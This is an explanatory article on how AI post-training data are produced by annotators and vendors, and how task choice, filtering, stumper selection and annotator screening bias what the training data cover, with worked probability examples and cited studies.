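# Data-labelling pipelines for AI training: how filtering and sample selection bias the data and limit what it covers

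## What a labelling pipeline produces and how selection changes it

A data-labelling pipeline is the series of steps by which AI developers turn human work into training examples for a model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of general text. After this stage, they can write fluently and reproduce many facts, but they don't yet reliably do what a user asks. Developers address this in post-training, a later stage that teaches the model how to behave and solve tasks. Much of the post-training data comes from annotators, usually contractors, who are paid to write, rate or check examples.

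Every step of a pipeline also leaves out some cases. For example, a lab may order chemistry problems but no geology problems, or a script may delete every prompt over a certain length. The training examples can therefore differ systematically from the cases the model will handle in use. A difference caused by how people or programs chose and dropped cases is a selection bias.

### What annotators make

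The simplest product is a demonstration, an example answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. The developer pairs the answer with a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax form, and trains the model to give that answer a higher probability.

Comparing two answers usually takes less time than writing one, so developers also collect preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one the annotator judged better. The pairs go to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer a to a prompt x a number r(x, a), and training fits these numbers so that

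P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))).

A person is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and has about an 88% chance of preferring an answer that scores two points higher than the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The annotators' opinions affect the language model only through those scores. If nobody compared answers to a particular kind of prompt, the reward model's scores for that kind are extrapolations.

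OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is one of the better documented cases. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five large companies have published about this stage of training, describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI's researchers split each ranking into all possible pairs, 6 from four answers and 36 from nine, and dropped the ties.

A program can grade some tasks, for example by checking whether code compiles and passes its tests. People supply the task and the test, the model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. In *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, Dzieza (2026) credits this kind of feedback with making models competent at software engineering. Training on human ratings alone had produced chatbots that sounded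 smart but were too unreliable to be useful.

Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a person or another model can use to grade an answer. Labs also commission simulated workplaces for models to practise in. Mercor, one of the largest data vendors, has what it calls world-building projects, in which teams of lawyers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and write a hundred or more of its documents. One such company is a mining firm considering a move into data centres. A different team then uses the documents to set tasks.

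Automatic grading removes the annotator's judgment from each answer, but someone still has to write the test. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), 虎嗅网's report on the data trade in China and Silicon Valley, reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems for evaluating models. A spot check of 138 of the problems found substantive faults in 59.4%.

### Who does the work in 2026

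Dzieza counts about half a dozen AI companies that buy this kind of data in bulk. They buy it from vendors such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit and manage the annotators. Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article from August, gives the same number of contractors and adds that Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day in total, or over $130 each.

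Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. If the weekly figure still roughly holds, fewer than 1% of them work in a given week, so the choice of who gets a task is already highly selective.

The money for labelling comes from very few buyers. Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, and Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. With so few buyers, which data get produced depends heavily on what a handful of research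 teams currently believe their models lack.

Pay varies widely with the kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys. At the other end, thousands of Mercor contractors earned $21 an hour tagging the contents of Instagram videos for Meta, then $16 after Mercor closed the project and reopened it under a new name. The older work of labelling images continues alongside projects in which one task takes a professional most of a day.

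### One item on its way through

The example below uses an invented item, a question about how to tell which of two metal salts has contaminated a water sample. Its steps follow the pattern that people across the industry described to Dzieza.

A labelling pipeline starts at the lab, where researchers find, for example, that their model is weak on chemistry and order chemistry data from a vendor. The vendor then looks for chemists. At Mercor, applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer, and those hired sign a contract, submit to a background check and install software that monitors the computer they work on. Tasks may then arrive in a chat channel at any hour. On one project, the tasks went to the annotators who responded fastest, so a chemist who was teaching a class when they arrived got none.

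Suppose our chemist gets a slot. She writes the question, an ideal answer (a demonstration, also called a "golden output") and a rubric. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people did all three, spending several hours on each task. Other projects divide the work, and some annotators only write out the reasoning that leads to the golden output, phrased as a chatbot thinking to itself. Often the lab wants only "stumpers", prompts on which its current model fails. The water question is then accepted only if the model gets it wrong, so even a question that chemists face every week is left out of the data if the model answers it correctly.

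Other annotators then check the finished item. Some grade answers against rubrics, and others grade the rubrics. The item then goes through filters, which are any rules, models or reviewers that remove items from the data. Vendors try to catch text that annotators secretly produced with a chatbot. Labs also apply their own rules, though Chalkidis found that most developers document their filtering poorly. For InstructGPT, OpenAI removed near-duplicate prompts and those containing personal information, capped the number of prompts from any one user, and cut every prompt longer than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If our chemist had pasted in a long laboratory report, the length rule alone would have removed her question.

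The remaining items go to the lab as a batch, and the project stops while researchers test how the batch affects the model. Labs have become stricter, and 虎嗅网 reports that they now run ablations (training with and without a given set of data and comparing the results) and blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be a mess. After the test, the lab may order more, change the specification, or drop the vendor. In one possibility Dzieza describes, the lab now wants only organic chemists. The woman who wrote the water question works on metals, so she would leave the project, and the next batch would contain nothing like her item.

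Nobody in that chain decided that the model didn't need analytical chemistry. The annotators also had little chance of noticing the gap, since they know the buyer only as "the client" and often don't know what the project is for.

### The selection formula

One line of probability describes what all these steps do together:

p(x, y | kept) = p(x, y) × P(kept | x, y) / P(kept)

Here x is the case, meaning the prompt and its circumstances, and y is its label, which can be an answer, a rating, or a choice between two answers. The term p(x, y) is how common that combination is among the candidates before any are dropped. P(kept | x, y) is the inclusion probability, the chance that a candidate with this case and label survives every step. P(kept) is the share of all candidates that survive, which is the average of the inclusion probabilities weighted by how common each combination is. The left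 side of the equation is the mix of cases and labels in the finished set, which the model trains on. The equation is Bayes' rule and holds for any pipeline.

If every combination of x and y has the same inclusion probability, then P(kept | x, y) equals P(kept), the two cancel, and the finished set has the same mix as the candidates. A filter can therefore discard 99% of the data without causing selection bias, as long as it discards every combination at the same rate. When the rates differ, the shift in the mix depends on the ratio between the shares kept, so a step that keeps 9% of common cases and 7% of rare ones shifts the mix exactly as far as a step that keeps 90% and 70%.

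If the inclusion probability depends on the case but not on the label, some kinds of case become scarcer while the labels within each kind keep their original proportions. OpenAI's length rule comes close to this, since it looked at the prompt and ignored the annotators' verdict. If the inclusion probability depends on the label as well, the labels shift too:

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) × P(kept | x, y) / P(kept | x)

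Chalkidis recounts, for example, that in Anthropic's early work on Claude, annotators could mark how strongly they preferred one answer. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest mark and treated all the remaining pairs the same. This is sensible because a faint preference is more likely to be noise. But the reward model then trained on few of the cases in which people found two answers almost equally good, and its training data did not record which of the remaining pairs had been closer than others.

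The formula covers only what happens after the candidates are collected, and they may already be a poor sample of the world. Prompts for InstructGPT, for example, came mainly from people using OpenAI's API and its test page. Even a pipeline that selected evenly from those prompts would have preserved whatever was peculiar about those users.

### How small losses add up

An item must pass every step to be included, so its probability of inclusion is the product of its probabilities of passing each step. Suppose a lab starts with 10,000 candidates, 1,000 of them of a rare kind, and each of five steps keeps 90% of the common items and 70% of the rare ones.

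| | Common cases | Rare cases | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| After assignment | 8,100 | 700 | 8.0% |
| After answering | 7,290 | 490 | 6.3% |
| After review | 6,561 | 343 | 5.0% |
| After filtering | 5,905 | 240 | 3.9% |
| After selection for training | 5,314 | 168 | 3.1% |

The inclusion probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for a common case and 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, for a rare one. Selection keeps about 55% of candidates overall and reduces the share of rare cases from 10% to about 3% (0.10 × 0.168 / 0.548).

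The drop in the rare share at any single step looks small. Review takes it from 6.3% to 5.0%, which a team that checks only its own step could attribute to chance. But each step multiplies the ratio of rare to common cases by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so five steps leave 28% of the original ratio. Real pipelines will be less regular, and some steps may raise the ratio. For example, a request for examples that the model gets wrong would do so if the model fails more often on rare cases.

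### Absent, too rare, or wrongly labelled

A finished training set can be inadequate for a given kind of case in three ways. It matters which one applies, because buying more data is the obvious response to all three but may not fix each of them.

A kind of case may be absent from the data, either because no candidate of that kind ever existed or because some step removed every one. The formula then multiplies by zero, and collecting ten times as much data by the same procedure still yields no such cases. Labs do not publish maps of their training data, but a map of benchmark coverage exists. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to 923 American occupations, and only 208 of the occupations had even one task with five or more benchmark prompts. The benchmarks reached 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.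 Mercor sells data to fill such gaps, so it has an incentive to find them, and training sets may be broader than public tests. Still, the uneven coverage is roughly what one would expect when buyers first order data for tasks that are easy to grade.

Or the kind may be present but too rare to learn from. Here more data does help. Ten times as many candidates in the example would leave about 1,681 rare cases instead of 168, which could be enough for some skills. But this is wasteful, because to finish with 1,000 rare cases the lab would need about 59,500 candidates and would also pay for about 31,600 common survivors. Rare cases would still make up only 3% of the survivors. If the training run has room for 5,000 examples and draws them at random from the survivors, about 153 will be rare, no matter how many survivors there are.

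Finally, the kind may be present in decent numbers with a skewed label. Sometimes the annotators introduce the skew because they share a mistaken view or a habit. Unlike random error, this annotator bias does not average out. Selection can also create the skew. In the water-sample example, suppose that half the questions have a definite answer and the evidence cannot settle the other half. Reviewers prefer definite answers and accept 90% of them, against 60% of the inconclusive ones. They accept 75% of all items, so the share of surviving items that are definite is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75, or 60%. A model that imitates these items will claim to know the answer too often. With 100 surviving items, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten percentage points either way, and a careful analyst might still suspect that the true figure is 50%. With 10,000 items, the margin shrinks to about one point,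 which appears to rule out the true figure.

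## Choosing which tasks and prompts to label

Developers first limit what a dataset covers when they choose where to get candidate tasks and prompts, before labelling begins. They take them from the logs of real users, ask annotators to invent them, work through their own topic lists, or pay professionals to simulate a workplace, and each source leaves out different things.

### How OpenAI collected prompts for InstructGPT

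OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to follow instructions, but few customers wrote instructions for its earlier model, GPT-3. That model mostly continued whatever text it received, so people would start a list of baby names, for example, and let the model extend it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI had its contractors write the first prompts instead. The contractors made up tasks of any kind, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and invented prompts for uses that people had mentioned when applying for access. To protect the applicants, one contractor first rewrote the applications as vague descriptions, which also removed much of the detail specific to each use.

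OpenAI released a model trained on this material in early 2021, and most later prompts came from people using it in the Playground, the company's test page. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products because consent was easier to get in the Playground, where it could show an alert that it might train on what people typed. The data therefore come from people experimenting with the model, and include no traffic from the applications they went on to build.

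OpenAI removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, and it capped each organisation at about 200 prompts. These rules favour variety over frequency, so a company that sends the same template 5,000 times may end up with a single example in the data. That suits a model meant to serve all customers about equally well, but not one meant to do well on the average request. Contractors also skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Over 96% of the dataset was in English.

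| | Written by contractors | Typed by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts with demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Training prompts with ranked answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Training prompts for the last stage, scored by the reward model | 0 | 31,144 |
| Median prompt length in the demonstration set (tokens) | 324 | 67 |
| Median demonstration length (tokens) | 18 | 39 |

Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts behind the demonstrations. Their prompts were typically almost five times as long as the customers', and the answers were half as long. Much of the extra length probably comes from the worked examples. OpenAI also made several training items from a single instruction of this kind by swapping its examples, so the count of 11,295 contractor prompts overstates the number of separate ideas. Contractors marked 0.9% of the training prompts in the demonstration set as sensitive, compared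 with 6.9% in the ranking set, where most prompts came from customers. People who invent tasks at work may not think to ask about something violent or embarrassing, or may prefer not to.

Even so, these prompts were much closer to real use than the public datasets of the time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, and compared the resulting models with one trained on about 13,000 of its own demonstrations. On customers' prompts, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%. The judges were OpenAI's own contractors, which may have favoured the in-house model, but Ouyang and colleagues also cite the mix of tasks as a reason. Public datasets lean towards classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically but made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming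 made up about 57%.

### What user logs contain

Companies seldom publish their users' conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. It compared them with prompts that people had written for training sets. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, 0.53% in the crowdsourced Open Assistant set, and practically none in Dolly, which experts wrote.

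WildChat's user messages averaged 296 tokens, compared with 110 in Dolly and 33 in Open Assistant. For InstructGPT, however, contractors wrote longer prompts than customers did. Annotators' prompts don't seem to differ from users' prompts in a consistent direction, so a correction that worked for one project could make the next one worse. Annotators can also write in languages other than English. Open Assistant's messages were 56% English, close to WildChat's 53%.

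Zhao and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They trained a copy of the same small model on each dataset and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in Open Assistant and ShareGPT, another collection of real chats, better than any copy except the one trained on the dataset being predicted. WildChat is many times larger than most of the other datasets, so its size could explain part of this result. In a second check, which used 10,000 prompts from each dataset, WildChat's prompts still overlapped almost completely with the others and also covered areas that the others lacked.

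A log still records only the people who used one service. WildChat's users had to find a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and agree to have their conversations published. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% asked for help with writing and 7% for code. Prompts can also differ greatly between logs. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that can search the web, reports that WildChat prompts are on average about ten times as long as the prompts it collected from real users.

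Prompts that become popular among users can also distort a log. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes two large groups of near-identical requests in a later version of WildChat, one based on a template for the image generator Midjourney that went viral in 2023. The researchers rated how skilfully people used the chatbot and classed 98% of the Midjourney chats as moderately skilled, which raised that category's share of the whole dataset. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing such logs, shows the same Midjourney cluster in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in another log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A lab that sampled only LMSYS-Chat-1M might overestimate users' interest in chemistry.

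To thin out these clusters, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) grouped WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. It also dropped transcripts shorter than 400 characters, which removed any conversation that consisted of one short question. Limiting the number of prompts from each user is harder. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of people writing stories with a chatbot, reports that some users returned to the same prompt repeatedly and that scrambled IP addresses did not reliably identify them.

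Even a random sample from a log may cover much less than it seems to. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 1,039,785 WildChat conversations and kept the 478,498 in English. It then removed immediate refusals and everything tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and drew 100,000 conversations at random from the rest. This was reasonable for the study, but a developer who trained on such a sample would have no conversations in other languages and few of the awkward requests that a public chatbot has to handle.

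Logs also miss tasks people have stopped bringing to the model. If a chatbot handles long contracts badly, lawyers will soon stop pasting them in, and a sample of next month's traffic will include few, if any, even though lawyers still need help with them.

### Topic lists and simulated workplaces

A developer can avoid this dependence on past users by listing topics and commissioning prompts for each. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) relays Business Insider's account of working documents that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. One xAI project used 700 prompts to improve conversation across a wide range of subjects. Google's manuals listed weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them.

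A list of subfields is useful because someone can check it. Having a model generate the prompts is cheap and adds breadth, but *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) argues that this is often done without a list that would guarantee prompts for each subfield. A list's headings may, however, be broader than the data under them. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) sorts SmolTalk, a published set of 1.1 million training examples, into seven categories. Five of the seven have only one source dataset each, and the one under "reasoning" is a collection of mathematics problems. A team that ticked off "reasoning" would have no examples in that category of, say, weighing conflicting witness statements.

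Prompts written to fit a heading may also differ from what people type. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports on a commercial article search system. Over 90% of artificial queries seemed to need help from a language model before the search could find the right article, compared with 27.8% of real queries from the same system. The real queries averaged 7 words and were often just keywords, while the artificial ones ran to between 10 and 20 words and used a richer vocabulary. The study tested a search system, but a lab that planned its labelling around the artificial queries would have paid to address a problem that most real queries didn't have.

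Simulated workplaces address a different gap, since people rarely type the whole context of their job into a chat window. In Mercor's world-building projects, according to Dzieza, teams get their own email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and use them to produce an invented company's documents. One worker described working several 16-hour days. Others saw references to a "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests that labs order such worlds in large numbers. Tasks can then depend on conflicts that a single prompt seldom captures, such as an email that contradicts a spreadsheet. But because a few strangers write all the files within days and for the same purpose, the files probably lack much of what a real company accumulates, such as ten years of superseded drafts or a folder that only one former employee understood.

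### Stumpers and selection on the outcome

Whatever the source, a lab may accept only stumpers. This is selection on the outcome, because the lab keeps a prompt only after seeing its current model fail on it. The effect on the mix follows from the selection formula:

share among stumpers = share among candidates × failure rate for that kind / average failure rate

In the invented example below, annotators submit 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. The lab tests its current model on all the prompts, and a year later it tests a stronger model on the same ones.

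| Kind of prompt | Candidates | Current model fails | Stumpers | Later model fails | Stumpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 5% | 40 | 1% | 8 |
| Hard but clear | 150 | 40% | 60 | 10% | 15 |
| Ambiguous or wrong answer key | 50 | 80% | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 6.3% | 63 |

Faulty prompts make up 5% of the candidates but 29% of the stumpers, the prompts the model fails. With the stronger model, they make up 63% of the stumpers. The failure rate for faulty prompts stays high because a model that answers correctly still fails if the answer key is wrong. As models improve, data selected by a stumper rule therefore needs more checking to reach the same quality. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in test sets, where filtering with stronger models left more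 items on which annotators disagreed.

The table also shows that the set goes out of date, because it records one model's weaknesses at one time. The later model would fail at most 23 of the 100 sound stumpers that the lab bought for the current model.

Annotators add to the problem by rewording questions until the model fails. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question wrong 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an annotator who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one failure. The accepted wording is then likely to be strange, on a subject the model handles well. Time pressure makes this worse. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target time for each prompt that stumped the model fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write prompts they couldn't answer, and then asked another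 chatbot whether the result sounded human.

### Adversarial against ordinary collection

In adversarial data collection, people write examples meant to make a model fail. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised test of the method's value for training. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups, which wrote questions about 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and a control group wrote questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and workers facing a model got another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group, about 11,300 per group in the BERT comparison.

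Training on adversarial questions, which are written to fool a model, improved results on adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a third model, was tested on questions that other workers had written to fool a RoBERTa model. It gave the exact answer to 21.9% of them after adversarial training and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. The result mostly reversed on datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 after training on ordinary questions. On the one that covers biomedicine, its exact-answer rate was 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

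Kaushik and colleagues also drew questions at random from all those written by workers trying to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded. A model trained on these scored 30.3% on the biomedical set. More than half of the drop in the biomedical score seems to come from discarding the failed attempts, and the rest from how people write when they want to fool a model. This split is rough because scores varied by several points between training runs. The workers had learned to avoid the kinds of questions BERT answered well. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of the questions that fooled BERT. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set narrowed the biomedical gap from about 12 points to 7.

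This was a single round against a fixed model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds. Workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. They wrote 550 sentences a round under each of three conditions: with no model, with the same model throughout, or with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers dropped sentences on which the checkers disagreed. Experts wrote about 1,000 test sentences without trying to fool any model.

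Ordinary collection gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds, but then its gains levelled off. After 20 rounds, training on data from the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on the ordinary data, which must have given about 79%. People scored 93.2%. A newer model, ALBERT, also did better with these data, reaching 85.8% compared with 83.1% on the ordinary ones. The advantage did not extend to other texts, as models from all three conditions scored about the same on two outside test sets. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

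The two studies are fairly consistent. Adversarial data can work better than ordinary data if there is a lot of it, the model keeps changing and someone removes the disputed items, but the gain may be limited to material similar to what the annotators worked on. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards and tasks that take about a minute, so it is unclear how far the numbers apply to a difficult question that takes a lawyer half a day.

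Labs still have a good reason to buy prompts that stump their models. If a model already handles 95% of ordinary tasks, a lab that orders 1,000 of them gets only 50 that its model fails, but pays for rubrics and reviews on all 1,000. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) argues more generally that a model already knows a great deal before post-training, so the value of a prompt depends on what it adds. In the paper's experiments, performance rose with both the amount of new information in the prompts and their coverage. This supports buying hard prompts, as long as they don't all come from the same few areas.

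### Drawing up a sampling plan

A sampling plan fixes which cases a lab will collect and how many of each. It starts with a written definition of the target use that states who will ask, for what purpose, in which languages, and with what documents and tools. Suppose a lab wants 10,000 finished items for a model meant to help working chemists. Logs show what chemists ask now, and the lab can use interviews and a list of subfields to add questions they have given up asking.

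The next step is to divide the target use into strata, groups that don't overlap and together cover all of it. A single overall score can hide an empty group. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that needs accurate answers, proper terminology, safety warnings and evidence from several specialties, and notes that an average coverage score of 0.50 can look reasonable while gaps remain. Too many strata, however, leave too few items in each. Twelve subfields, five kinds of task and four languages make 240 combinations, or about 42 items each. Separate quotas for subfields, tasks and languages usually work better, with combined quotas only for the few combinations that matter most.

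Quotas can match each stratum's share of the target use, with a minimum for rare strata. There is some evidence that balance helps. *CDT* (2025) compared eight public training sets and found that those with wider coverage and a more even spread generally produced models with higher scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. But eight is a small sample, and some sets with similar coverage and balance produced quite different models, perhaps because of the quality of their answers. Quotas should count finished items. If only 17% of rare cases survive the pipeline, as in the example in the first section, a minimum of 500 requires about 3,000 candidates. Stumpers should count towards the same quotas, and the lab should record which model failed on each one and after how many rewordings. An expert who hasn't seen the model's answer can then check that the question has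 a clear answer.

The lab should also reserve a share, say 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts, for a random sample of the whole target use, with no screening for difficulty. This sample can include kinds of request that nobody thought to list. If one in a thousand requests is of a particular kind, 2,000 random draws have about an 86% chance of including at least one. The model's failure rate on the sample also shows how unusual the prompts that stump it are. Both uses require that nobody replace the dull or awkward prompts in the sample.

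Quotas deliberately change the mix of items, so the plan has to record by how much. If radiochemistry makes up 2% of the target use and a minimum quota raises it to 5% of the items, the lab gives each radiochemistry item a weight of 0.4 when it calculates an average that reflects real use.

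## Recruiting, screening and managing annotators

Even a well-planned set of prompts will get skewed labels if the annotators share the same biases. Who does the labelling depends on who sees the advertisement, passes the screening test, gets tasks, and stays when the pay falls. Vendors publish little about these steps, and one of the fullest accounts of such a test is still OpenAI's from 2022.

### How OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT

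OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Earlier projects had mostly collected preferences about summaries, but InstructGPT's prompts could be about anything, including violent, sexual or political subjects. OpenAI therefore wanted annotators who would notice harmful answers and understood what different groups find offensive. Ouyang and colleagues describe the four-part test it used to screen candidates.

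Candidates flagged sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, in prompts and answers that OpenAI's researchers had already labelled. They also ranked several model answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI compared these rankings with its researchers' own. Candidates then wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed careful handling, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, OpenAI asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, because it wanted a team that covered many groups but for legal reasons couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria.

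OpenAI set soft thresholds of 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers could not score the question about cultural groups objectively, so they used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymised results.

Nineteen of the annotators later answered a voluntary survey. Three quarters were under 35, the gender split was fairly even, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

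It is hard to tell whether the test improved the labels. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test evidently didn't select annotators who agreed unusually often, but agreement is a poor measure of skill with sensitive prompts, which was much of what OpenAI was looking for.

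### How an agreement test favours like-minded people

Comparing candidates' labels with the researchers' own is a sensible way to catch careless candidates if the researchers are right. On a contested question, such as whether a joke about a religion is offensive, it also penalises careful candidates who disagree with the researchers.

Suppose a screening test has 28 clear questions and 12 contested ones. Half the applicants share the researchers' outlook and half don't, but all are equally careful and match the researchers' answers on 90% of the clear questions. On the contested questions, like-minded applicants match them 80% of the time and dissenters 40%. If the answers are independent and the pass mark is 75%, about 99% of like-minded applicants and 59% of dissenters pass, so dissenters make up 37% of the team. At a pass mark of 85%, the pass rates fall to 74% and 6%, and dissenters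 make up only 8% of the team. A lab that raises the pass mark to get better annotators may therefore be selecting mostly for people who share its researchers' outlook.

OpenAI's threshold was already fairly demanding, since researchers in an earlier summarisation project cited by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The agreement rates for InstructGPT suggest that the screening had a small effect on the range of opinion, but they pool all kinds of prompt and could hide a larger effect on contested ones. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

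A lab can avoid much of the problem by counting only the clear questions towards the pass mark. In the example, both kinds of applicant would then pass at the same rate. The lab can keep the contested questions in the test if it asks applicants to explain their answers and grades the explanations.

### Advertisements, AI interviews and matching

Vendors now screen far more people than OpenAI did, and they automate much of the screening. Contrary Research, an investment-research outlet, reports that Mercor had evaluated about 468,000 applicants by February 2025. People hear about the work through LinkedIn posts, job boards and acquaintances, and Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. One screenwriter Dzieza interviewed found the company through a link in a Writers Guild of America Facebook group.

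Many of Dzieza's interviewees had lost work to AI or could not find any. A pool of annotators recruited from such people probably has too few of the professionals employers most want to keep. It may also lack people with up-to-date knowledge, since someone who left a profession two years ago will write tasks about how it worked then.

Mercor's AI interviewer talks to each candidate for 20 minutes, asking questions based on their résumé and following up on their answers. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles add a written exercise in judging a chatbot's answers. A pass also counts for other compatible roles, so a doctor who has shown sound diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to prove it again for each one.

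Automated interviews test professional knowledge more directly than InstructGPT's screening did, but an automated interviewer repeats its mistakes across hundreds of thousands of interviews. It might consistently underrate people who speak hesitantly, for example, whereas the differing biases of many human interviewers would partly cancel out.

Mercor also uses data on people's performance on past projects to match them to new ones. Past work is usually better evidence than a résumé, but the record depends on what earlier reviewers rewarded. An expert whose unusual answers got low marks will receive fewer tasks, and so have fewer chances to improve the record. Matching can therefore screen annotators for agreement with reviewers on every project.

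The highly qualified annotators in a vendor's pool may not be the ones doing the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a blog post, recounts a year-long investigation into Scale AI by the outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others on minimal wages kept doing the tasks. A lab that cares about expertise should therefore ask who worked on each item.

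### How much annotators' backgrounds change labels

The evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements of taste or offence is fairly old. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) credits Sap and colleagues (2022) with showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label toxic. Kirk and colleagues, who released the crowdsourced feedback dataset PRISM in 2024, argued for collecting preferences about chatbots from a demographically diverse group. Newer studies give a better idea of how large the differences are.

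For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot answers on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings for emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 rated the answers 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, which are larger than the differences in average score.

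Ali and colleagues tested gender, age, politics and ethnicity against each of the five qualities and found no significant effect in 13 of the 20 combinations. The prompts all concerned gender and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so people may disagree less about ordinary requests.

The differences between groups' ratings carried over into trained models. Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' changed the emotional awareness result by 5.0 percentage points, and using White instead of Black participants' ratings changed it by 4.7. Using women's ratings instead of men's changed the toxicity result by 3.4 points.

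Age may deserve more attention in recruiting annotators than it gets. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and choose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, its rank dropped from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one.

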